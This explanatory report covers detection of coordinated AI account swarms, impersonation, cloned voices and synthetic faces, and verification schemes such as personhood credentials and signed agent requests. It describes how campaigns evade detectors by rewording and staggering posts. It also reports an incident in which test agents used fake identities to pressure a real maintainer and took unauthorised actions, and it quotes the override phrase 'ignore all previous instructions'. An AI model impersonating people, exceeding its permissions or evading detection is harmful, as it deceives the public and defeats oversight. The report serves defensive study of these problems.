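For forty accounts among 10,000, this minimum is 0.53. The car-park operator put only 25 of the forty on the large network, which would raise the minimum there to 0.71 if that network also had 10,000 accounts. Combining independent kinds of evidence of equal strength lowers the minimum, and using four kinds, such as links, hashtags, replies and reposts, halves it. Practical methods generally need a signal stronger than the minimum because they can't examine every possible group of forty.

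Even a reliable difference from chance may be too small to matter. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of coordinated Chinese-language accounts on Japanese-language X, found that posts by the coordinated group made up 1.83% of what other accounts reposted. At that rate, an account that made 1,000 reposts would repost the group about 18 times by chance. Thirty times would be statistically unusual but still only 3% of the account's reposts. The researchers therefore required at least half of an account's actions of a given type to target the group, in addition to correcting for the number of accounts they tested.

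### The argument about swarms

All these tests need coordinated accounts to leave similar traces. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a policy article that appeared in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI agents can avoid doing so. They define a malicious swarm by five properties:

- Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, so the nurse can mention next month the night shift she complained about today.
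- They pursue a shared aim but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt as they go to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can work on several platforms.

Tests for synchrony detect accounts that act alike at the same times, but a swarm can give each account its own slang, picture and daily rhythm. If the forty car-park accounts also avoid common links and hashtags, they may have only a subject and an opinion in common, and real residents who want parking share those too.

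Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously check live traffic for statistically unusual coordination, rather than judge whether posts are true, and submit to public audits. Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels posts likely to come from a swarm, explains why and lets users hide them. Scoring posts on the user's own device would protect privacy, though swarms could feed the system false reports about their opponents. Researchers would also release simulated swarms into artificial social networks to find out which detectors fail. Schroeder and colleagues aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, but do not expect any defence to stop them all. They report no trial of these measures.

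### Testing detectors on campaigns written by language models

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much rewording and timing matter. They collected over a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts, then added groups of 5 to 20 invented channels, written by a language model, to their copy of the data. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and up to four posts that pushed a fictional claim. The scores below are AUC.

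| What the detector compares | Easy campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy one text | 0.36 to 0.53 when each rewords it |
| Posting times | 0.95 to 0.97 when posts come within five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread over six hours |
| Links | 1.00 when posts carry the same link | No better than guessing without it |
| Meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 at one vaguer post a day |

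An operator can reword posts, stagger them and drop links with almost no effort. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better against these changes than matching wording, timing or links, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But a method with an AUC of 0.87 can still be useless to a reviewer. When the campaign posted only once a day, the ten most suspicious channels included at most one campaign channel on average, because some ordinary channels resembled one another more than the campaign's channels did.

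False alarms were also more common in some communities than in others. To catch 80% of the channels in the campaign that was hardest to detect, the detector had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels. The rate was 30% for channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels and zero for Israeli channels. These percentages are rough because some of the groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the pattern to channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same state outlets. They recommend checking a detector's errors separately for each community.

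The two researchers also tried the kind of simulation that Schroeder and colleagues propose, in which language models played the ordinary channels too. Every detector failed, including the one that compared meaning, whose AUC fell to about 0.6. The campaign channels published more cover posts than before, which diluted the signal, but the larger problem was that the simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as real ones, by the detector's measure. Such a simulation can supply campaigns whose members are known, but its ordinary channels first need to vary realistically.

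In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) studied how coordination arises by simulating a network of 40 ordinary agents and 10 campaign agents, which were asked to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version, the campaign agents knew only the goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they also met regularly to discuss and vote on strategy. Teammates received 82% of the campaign agents' reposts when the agents knew only the goal, 96% when they knew their teammates and 94% when they also planned together. An investigator looking for messages in which agents agreed on a plan might therefore find none, even though the agents were working together.

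These agents were not hard to spot. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of their posts averaged about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary agents. However, nobody had told them to hide, and the researchers ran each version only three times. The experiment shows that agents can coordinate with very little direction, but it did not test whether they can vary their language enough to escape detection while doing so.

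### Doubts about the threat and about the detectors

It is unclear how much harm coordinated campaigns do. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the best-known campaign, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. The research found that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. If campaigns change so little, monitoring everyone to find them is harder to justify. Schroeder and colleagues respond that human operators were slow and expensive, and that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout might miss. AI removes much of the cost, but nobody has yet tested on a real swarm the prediction that cheaper campaigns will persuade more people.

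Other critics question the research on detection. *Demystifying misconceptions in social bots research*, by Cresci, Yang and co-authors (2025), is among the works Ariyarathne and colleagues cite on the errors that come from simple cues such as follower counts. The 815 flagged accounts in the fox8 study show how large such errors can be. Coordination research has had similar problems. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pantè and others that added ordinary accounts to data on state campaigns for comparison. With these accounts included, the study no longer found the evidence of coordination between different states that earlier studies had suggested.

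Real movements are often coordinated too. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found in posts from one day in October 2018 was 404 accounts posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president a message after each gun death. The accounts posted matching hashtags, but their owners may just have supported stricter gun laws. Hidden campaigns can also recruit sincere people. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites research on activists who unknowingly spread a state's messages.

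A false alarm can do political damage. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may call their opponents bots to discredit them. An AI shield could make such an accusation more believable if it labelled a real nurse's complaint as the work of a swarm.

Defenders of detection reply that a monitor can judge how accounts behave without judging their opinions. That protects unpopular views, but a monitor could still flag a sudden burst of genuine protest, and the *Science* article concedes that attackers may train swarms to imitate one. The article's better safeguard is to have companies disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordination and provide a way to correct mistakes. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that people inspect suspicious groups before drawing conclusions. Reviewers can also look for other evidence, such as shared log-in records or a model provider's account of a campaign.

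People persuaded by a campaign are especially hard to tell from its members. In TeleTwin's simulation, some ordinary channels saw the campaign's claims and repeated them in their own words. In each of two runs, the detector wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels, including 11 that had done this. A resident who repeats the invented nurse's argument at length could likewise be mistaken for the forty-first account. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest examining an account's history and who influenced whom. A reviewer would have to read what the account did before the campaign. Its age alone proves little, since most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old.

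## Detecting impersonation

A platform can sometimes find a coordinated group by comparing its members, but an impostor may need only one account and one message. How to expose it depends on whom it claims to be. If an agent claims only to be human, a reviewer has no original to compare it with. If it claims to be a particular person, such as the chairman of a tennis club, someone can ask that person. If it claims to be another agent or a service, its target may be a program that accepts names and descriptions without checking them.

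| The agent passes as | Signals | Check | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some human being | A life story that changes between posts, or odd replies to unexpected questions | Comparing the account with its own history and with other accounts | A careful operator avoids contradictions, and some honest people seem odd |
| A particular person or organisation | A new number or account, or an unusual request | Asking that person through a contact known beforehand | The impostor may control the known contact too |
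| Another agent or service | A familiar name at a new address, or a request outside the agent's role | Confirming the agent with its operator | Someone may have taken over the genuine agent |

### Passing as some human being

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to impersonate people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the team posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 to measure whether they could change people's minds. The team posted more than 1,700 comments on the forum, which had over 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The invented identities included a sexual assault survivor,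 a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The forum's rules forbade AI-generated comments, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers emailed them after it was over. Reddit said it hadn't known either. The number of comments would not have exposed the accounts, because 1,700 over four months is about 14 a day, or less than one a day for each account.

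The experiment is weaker evidence about agents that run unattended, because people reviewed the comments before posting them. It also did not measure detection, and some members may have suspected an account without telling anyone.

The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" (Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*). In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. The university stood by its approval of the study and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later said it would not publish the results, while Reddit's chief lawyer called the work "improper and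 highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

The dispute is about whether an important research question can justify a study without consent. Members who knew about the bots would have been on their guard, so a study with full consent could not have measured the same thing. But that argument would justify almost any deception in research, and these members had been debating painful subjects with bots posing as people.

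### What Turing tests measure

Participants in a Turing test do consent, and they know a machine is taking part. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding study participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The table covers 1,023 games, including some with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

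| AI system | Share of games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a page of instructions to act like a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Adding it doubled GPT-4.5's success, so a provider that tested only the model without a persona would learn little about what an operator can do with it.

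Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona picked the real human only 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they noticed differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Many relied on writing style, the flow of the conversation or a gut feeling. Small talk was their most common approach, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. They did best when they said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions with phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few interrogators tried an override, so the accuracy of this method is uncertain, and operators can prepare agents for it. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy.

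A newer test in Finnish gave a similar result. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges made the right final decision in 17 of 36 games, the wrong one in 16, and could not decide in three. With so few games, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 63%.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) disagree that language models have passed the Turing test. They argue that earlier studies did not follow Turing's instructions precisely. When they followed them, only one participant misidentified the model. But they used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so either the stricter rules or the weaker model could explain the difference.

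Forum readers have less reason to be suspicious than interrogators in a Turing test, who are told that one of two people is a machine. Readers also have no confirmed human to compare the account with. A moderator, however, can read months of posts rather than the interrogator's eight messages. This allows the moderator to look for contradictions, such as a self-described nurse forgetting shifts she has mentioned, and to use the tests of behaviour and coordination described earlier. A credential proving that a human holds the account would be stronger evidence than any of these checks.

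### The false Marco Rubio

When an agent or a person imitates a specific individual, small details outside the conversation may expose the impostor. In mid-June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. The impostor left text and voice messages for at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted in Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). The voice messages used an AI-generated imitation of Rubio's voice. The reports do not establish whether an agent ran the campaign or a person used AI tools to make the messages, but recipients would have needed the same checks either way.

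The cable suggested that the impostor was after information or access to accounts. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the sender's display name looked like an email address but did not work as one. A recipient could have discovered that without analysing the voice.

In *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, Lee (2025) reports that one official called the Rubio hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Lee also describes an earlier impersonation of Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, in which the caller appeared to have the contacts from her personal phone but did not call from her number. Knowing whom to contact is therefore poor evidence of identity. These cases may also make simple checks look more effective than they are, since an impersonation that nobody notices is not reported.

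### How well people recognise cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether people could detect cloned voices by listening. They recorded 220 speakers and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using only two recorded answers from each person. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and, without mentioning AI, asked whether the same person was speaking in both.

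| Pair of clips | How often the median listener said "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two speakers with similar voices | 11% |

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, so they called about a third of the real voices fake. Longer clips and unscripted speech made this task easier. The average clip lasted about five seconds, and a real conversation would give a listener more speech to judge.

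If 100 of 10,000 phone calls used cloned voices and people judged them as accurately as these listeners did, they would catch about 61 of the clones but also flag about 3,230 genuine calls. Fewer than 2% of the calls they flagged would use cloned voices.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues ran two experiments with 50 listeners each. Every listener heard 40 human voices and 40 artificial ones, which were clones in one experiment and newly invented voices in the other. Clones could sound as real as human voices, but not more real. Listeners rated both kinds of artificial voice as more dominant than human voices, and some artificial voices as more trustworthy. This might help an impostor who gives orders.

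The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from both the human and the artificial recordings. That made the comparison fair, but it may also have removed clues that a listener could use in an ordinary call.

### Synthetic faces

A search for stolen photographs won't detect a fake account's profile picture if the face is AI-generated. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. Results for video with sound vary more. People barely beat chance in some studies, but they were right at least 80% of the time in a large study of political speeches, possibly because they knew how the politicians normally spoke.

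In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that 283 people with exceptional skill at recognising faces were better at detecting synthetic faces than 381 people of ordinary ability. A platform could use such people as reviewers, but the study used faces from generative adversarial networks, one type of image generator, and other generators may leave different flaws.

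Knowing the person may not help either. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* used ChatGPT and its image generator to make new pictures of celebrities. The researchers suspect that these tools do better with more famous people, whose photographs are probably more common in the training data. If so, someone less famous, such as the chairman of a tennis club, would be harder to copy by the same method. Participants saw the images at a reasonable size and could not use phones, so someone glancing at a small picture on a phone may be worse at spotting a fake.

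### How likeness matching works

Software can check whether a face belongs to a particular person, rather than whether it looks artificial. YouTube began offering such a tool to some creators in 2025 and extended it to all eligible adult creators in May 2026. YouTube's help page and Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, describe how it works.

1. *Enrolment.* The person agrees to the use of biometric technology and submits a government identity document and a short video of their face. Checking these may take up to five days and keeps an impostor from enrolling as someone else.
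2. *Matching.* Software turns the face into a template, a mathematical description that it can compare with other faces. It searches each newly uploaded video once, but doesn't search older videos.
3. *Review by the person.* Possible matches appear in a list. The person can request removal for breach of privacy, make a copyright complaint, or archive the match and leave the video online.
4. *Decision by YouTube.* The company considers each removal request and may refuse it, for instance because the video is parody or satire.

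The review matters because a match does not prove that a video is fake. YouTube warns that the list may include genuine footage, such as a clip from the person's own channel that someone else has uploaded. The enrolled person is well placed to recognise such footage, but she also has an interest in removing videos that criticise her, which is a good reason not to let her decide alone.

False matches also become more likely as more people enrol. If a million people had enrolled and the software wrongly matched a stranger's face to a template once in every million comparisons, each face in a new video would produce one false match on average. The help page gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot work out how often false matches occur.

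A match still doesn't lead to automatic removal, but the consequences have become more serious. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (August 2026) describes likeness claims, which can block a video completely and can be filed by the person shown or a representative. The uploader can dispute a claim on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is parody or in the public interest, that it is unaltered, or that the person does not appear in it. According to PPC Land, YouTube's announcement gave no timetable for reviewing disputes and no figure for how many succeed. A mistaken claim could therefore keep a genuine video offline for some time.

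YouTube also says that creators have asked it to remove relatively few videos, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). This could mean that harmful fakes are rare or that the tool misses them. YouTube acknowledges that the tool misses some and asks creators to report those manually.

The tool misses several kinds of impersonation. It compares only faces, although Biometric Update's *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* says that voice matching should follow later in 2026. It can't identify someone who hasn't enrolled, and it can't search other services, so it would have missed the false Rubio's Signal messages.

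Face matching can't detect an agent that impersonates someone only in text. If an agent copied a club chairman's name and manner and wrote to members, the platform could instead look for a new account that uses an existing member's name and soon contacts that member's friends. This check would also flag people who share a member's name and people who have lost access to an old account, so the platform should ask the original account holder before suspending anyone.

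### Agents that deceive other agents

An agent has no face or voice for another agent to recognise. When the letting assistant needs a plumber, it may look for a booking agent by reading names and descriptions that the agents' operators wrote. An impostor can copy a known firm's name, claim to be its official agent, or promise exactly the service the assistant is looking for. If the assistant believes the description, it may give the impostor a tenant's address and phone number.

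The deception can also be about authority. In the attack on Magentic-One, the agents had no separate record they could use to check the user's supposed permission. Even a correct name may be misleading if anyone can post as any agent, as journalists reported of Moltbook.

An operator can keep a list of approved agents that records their addresses, who runs them and which tasks they are permitted to do. Software checks each request, including how the other agent describes itself, against that list. It should stop the exchange if a familiar name appears at a new address, or if a plumber's agent asks for bank details. Signed requests can prove which key-holder sent a message, but an attacker who takes over the genuine agent can pass this check too. In that case, checking whether the requested task is permitted matters more than checking the agent's name.

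An agent can also invent human identities without being told to. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that one of its test agents had used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept harmful code. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

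In this test, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and some of the task instructions were faulty. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The maintainer could refuse based on the code alone, without proving that the supporters were invented. A reviewer can handle other requests the same way. For example, the treasurer can ask to see the contract for the court repairs before deciding whether the note sounds like the chairman.

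In the same incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Several agents could act under one name, so an investigator could tell them apart only with a log that identifies the agent as well as the account. AISI's staff discovered the activity through unusual data transfers out of its systems, not by recognising the false identities. They stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but some of the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

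### Detectors of AI text and synthetic media

Even a perfect detector of AI writing would be bad at identifying impostors. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 messages come from impostors who use AI, and 297 of the other 990 come from honest people who use AI to polish their drafts. The detector would flag 307 messages, about 3% of them from impostors. It would also miss any impostor who wrote without AI.

The fox8 study showed that text detectors make mistakes, especially on very short posts. A message such as "Are you still at your desk?" gives a detector just as little text to analyze, so an operator should not treat a detector's score on long essays as evidence of how well it works on short messages.

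General-purpose AI models have not done well at telling human speech from machine speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models classified spoken dialogues with an average accuracy of 45%, compared with 73% for human judges. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models called most dialogues human, which would mostly produce missed detections, while one leaned towards calling them machine, which would mostly produce false alarms. A single accuracy figure can obscure this difference. Because these models were not built to detect synthetic speech, the results do not show how well specialised detectors work.

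Specialised detection tools also have limitations. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* concludes from earlier research that current tools are not accurate enough to separate real from fake content. Barrington and colleagues observe that most detection methods analyse recordings rather than calls in progress. By the time a recording is analysed, the person who answered the call may already have acted.

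Watermarks and attached records of origin remove some of the guesswork from detection. YouTube checks for SynthID, a hidden watermark, and for C2PA metadata, which records how a file was made or edited. A valid mark is good evidence that a particular tool made the video, but a video without one may still be artificial because not every tool adds a mark. A mark also doesn't show whether the person in the video gave permission.

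Laboratory scores also depend on conditions that a monitor won't encounter. In the study of cloned voices, half of the clips in the real-or-fake task were artificial, and every listener knew to expect fakes. A bank or club might receive one cloned call in thousands, over a poor line, from someone who rushes the listener.

Operators should therefore test a detector on their own genuine messages and count the false alarms. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) provides 557 pairs of dialogues from Jones and Bergen's experiment for testing automated judges. A detector that fails on these is unlikely to be useful. But the AI participants are ELIZA, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, all older than the models an impostor could use today, so a detector that succeeds still needs to be tested on newer agents.

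### Checking through a second channel

The person named on a request usually knows whether they made it. Asking them takes a few minutes, and their answer doesn't depend on how convincing the message, voice or picture is. If a call takes £3 of the treasurer's time and a false invoice would cost the club £6,000, the call is worthwhile by the earlier formula whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 0.05%.

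The second channel has to be independent of the first. A phone number in the chairman's email signature doesn't help if the impostor controls the chairman's email account or wrote the signature. An incoming call doesn't help either, because the impostor can make it with a cloned voice. The following procedure also works for a request from an agent, in which case the person to contact is the agent's operator.

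1. *Hold the action.* Do not send money, passwords, codes or files yet, even if the message sets a deadline.
2. *Leave the conversation.* Do not use any number, link or address that the message contains.
3. *Contact the person another way.* Call a number that was on file before the request arrived, or speak face to face.
4. *Ask an open question.* "What would you like me to pay today?" is better than "Did you send this?", because a busy person may simply say yes.
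5. *Compare the details.* Check the amount, the recipient and the account number. If the person doesn't answer or a detail differs, keep holding the action.
6. *Save and report the message.* If it was false, tell the platform, the person it imitated and anyone else who may receive one like it.

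## Verifying that an account is a person or an authorised agent

A forum can't phone ten thousand members to check who they are, and detectors of fake accounts would wrongly flag too many real members. It can instead let honest people and agents prove what they are, so that others can be more careful with accounts that offer no proof. Such proof doesn't depend on how an account sounds, so better AI writing doesn't weaken it.

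### How a personhood credential works

A *personhood credential* is a digital proof that its holder is a human being, and it need not reveal who the holder is. Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s, and *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) applied the idea to the problem of AI-run accounts. The credentials rely on the fact that AI systems can't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

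Suppose the town forum asks a new member for a credential.

1. *Enrolment.* She first gives an issuer, such as a government office or a company, some evidence that depends on the physical world. It could be a passport, a tax number or an iris scan.
2. *Duplicate check.* The issuer makes sure that it hasn't given her a credential before.
3. *Storage.* Her phone keeps the credential. It expires after a while, or she has to confirm from time to time that she still holds it, which limits the use of stolen credentials.
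4. *Proof.* When the forum asks, her phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the forum that she holds a valid credential without showing which one.
5. *Pseudonym.* Her phone also produces a code name for this forum alone. If she tries to open another account there, the same code name turns up and the forum can refuse.

In a simple kind of zero-knowledge proof, the forum sends random challenges, and someone without a credential has only a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. Such a person would get forty in a row right about once in a trillion attempts. The answers look like random numbers, so the forum learns nothing from them except that the user has a credential.

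One way to make the pseudonym is to calculate

pseudonym = H(s, name of the site),

where s is a long secret number that never leaves the phone and H is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The same s and the same site always give the same pseudonym. Another site receives one that looks unrelated, and without s neither the sites nor the issuer can connect the two, even if they pool their records. The proof also has to show that the phone used the s that belongs to the credential, or the member could invent a new one for every account.

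Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving one credential per person, because a single issuer would have too much power. The number of verified accounts one person can open is then the number of accepted issuers multiplied by the number of accounts allowed per credential. With three issuers and one account per credential, the car-park operator could open three accounts and would need thirteen helpers to reach forty. If the forum allowed three accounts per credential, the operator would need only four helpers.

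### World and its regulators

The best-known system in use is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. According to Thubron's *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users*, World enrols people with a device called the Orb, which photographs the eye with infrared cameras, turns the image into a code and compares that code with a global database. If there is no match, the person receives a World ID.

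Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3* gives the company's own figures for July 2026: more than 39 million users, more than 18 million people verified with an Orb, and more than 475 million proofs issued. Fewer than half of the users had therefore had an iris scan, and the number verified was about 2% of World's goal of a billion people. The proof count is hard to interpret because Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that an executive said in April that people had used their credentials 150 million times, and the two figures may count different things.

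Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign have integrated World ID, and *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports a launch aimed at banks. But World ID now has three levels of verification. The highest uses the iris, the middle an official identity document, and the lowest a selfie. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can already fake selfie checks, so a service that accepts the lowest level gets much weaker evidence that an account belongs to a person.

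Kenya banned World a month after its launch. Thubron also lists bans, suspensions or serious orders in Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Brazil and Bavaria, and investigations in France and South Korea, mostly over privacy. Adler and colleagues mention that some governments later lifted their restrictions. World says that it doesn't keep the original images unless a user agrees. This only partly addresses the privacy objection, because checking for duplicates still requires a stored record to compare new scans with, and people can't replace their irises if that record leaks.

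The duplicate check also gets harder as the system grows. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in a billion comparisons, a system with 18 million people enrolled would turn away about 1.8% of new applicants as duplicates, and one with a billion enrolled would turn away about 63%. A worldwide system therefore needs a far lower error rate than one for a single town.

### Signed requests from agents

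An agent can't enrol as a person, but its operator can sign what it sends. Any bot can claim a well-known name when it visits a website. The Web Bot Auth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is trying to let websites check such claims using a pair of cryptographic keys.

1. The operator keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and publishes a public key, which can check signatures but can't make them.
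2. It lists the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
3. The agent's software signs chosen parts of each request and adds a line that tells the receiving site where to find the directory.
4. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. If somebody has altered a signed part on the way, the check fails.

Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google, set out the scheme in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The IETF working group has since replaced their proposal with its own draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (September 2026), which is not yet a standard. The group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April, according to *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol.

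Cloudflare already checks these signatures for websites that use its security products. According to the same guide, Cloudflare recommends an expiry time of about a minute and doesn't check the one-time numbers that would expose a repeated request. Someone who copied a signed request might therefore be able to resend it within that minute.

A signature ties a request to a key and a web address. If an impostor registers an address that resembles a letting agency's and publishes a key there, the impostor's signatures will be valid too, so the receiving site still needs a list of approved agents.

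### For whom an agent acts, and within what limits

An applicant couldn't tell from the letting assistant's signature whether the agency had authorised the assistant to ask for a salary slip. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a scheme in which a user creates a digital authorisation for an agent. Anyone who deals with the agent can then check that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted the action. The paper compares this to the permission a calendar application needs before it can read someone's appointments. The scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards for granting such permissions and for logging in.

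The assistant's authorisation might name the agency, allow the assistant to offer viewings and ask for a phone number, and expire at the end of the year. If the assistant asked for bank details, an applicant's own agent could refuse automatically, even though the request carried a genuine signature.

An agent can exceed its spending limit by placing several orders at once. Suppose it may spend £500 a day and sends two orders for £300 at the same moment. If each shop checks the limit before the other order registers, both will see £500 available and the agent will spend £600. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money for each order before approving it, so the first order would leave £200 and the second would be refused. It also proposes checking the agent against the same record of authority that covers the organisation's human staff. Several companies have issued their own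 payment protocols. Google's ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction, and Visa's lets merchants verify an agent.

An agent can also admit to being an AI but falsely claim to represent a user. On an auction site, one seller might run five bidding agents, each supposedly for a different collector, to push up a price. Adler and colleagues suggest linking agents to personhood credentials, so the site could tell that one person was running all five without learning who it was. World released tools for this in April 2026. Shopify was testing them, and the login company Okta was preparing a trial version of a similar feature.

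The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper, published in February, for a project that would adapt existing identity systems to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, it is about how organisations should identify and control agents that can use their internal systems, so it has more to do with agents inside companies than with personas on social networks. The paper drew over 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk listed for 10 November, was to present the next steps. Operators can't yet cite this project to claim that they comply with a NIST standard for agent identity.

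### What a valid proof leaves open

| Proof | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | A human being enrolled and is within this site's limit on accounts | Who that person is, and who or what writes the posts now |
| Signed request | The holder of a particular key sent it, and nobody has changed the signed parts | Whether the key-holder is honest |
| Delegation | A user permitted this agent to take this kind of action | Whether the user understood the permission, and how the agent uses it |

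A person can verify an account and then hand it to an agent, for example to run a romance scam on a dating site. The site would then have to detect the agent from the account's behaviour, such as activity at every hour of the day. If a site doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential, Adler and colleagues also expect "authentication farms", in which people are paid to pass the check and bots then take over. People already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, for a fraction of a cent each.

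With a limit, the buyer needs a new person for every few accounts. If renting a credential cost £20, forty car-park accounts would cost £800, which a developer with an interest in the car park could easily afford. A million accounts would cost £20 million. Personhood credentials are therefore a better defence against mass campaigns than against small local ones. They also don't protect the treasurer, since whoever forged the chairman's note could be a verified person.

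Signed agents have a similar gap. As TinyFish's *Web Bot Auth Signs the Sender* points out, a signature identifies the sender but doesn't show whether its conduct is acceptable. The shopping assistant could sign every reminder it sends on a customer's bad evenings, and if its delegation permitted reminders, every check would succeed. An investigator can still use the signature, like any agent identifier, to find out whose logs to ask for.

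### Duties to disclose an AI

Credentials are mostly voluntary, but European Union law requires some disclosure. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains these duties. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system professionally.

| Duty under Article 50 | Who has it | Applies from |
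|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know that they are interacting with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, sound and video | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

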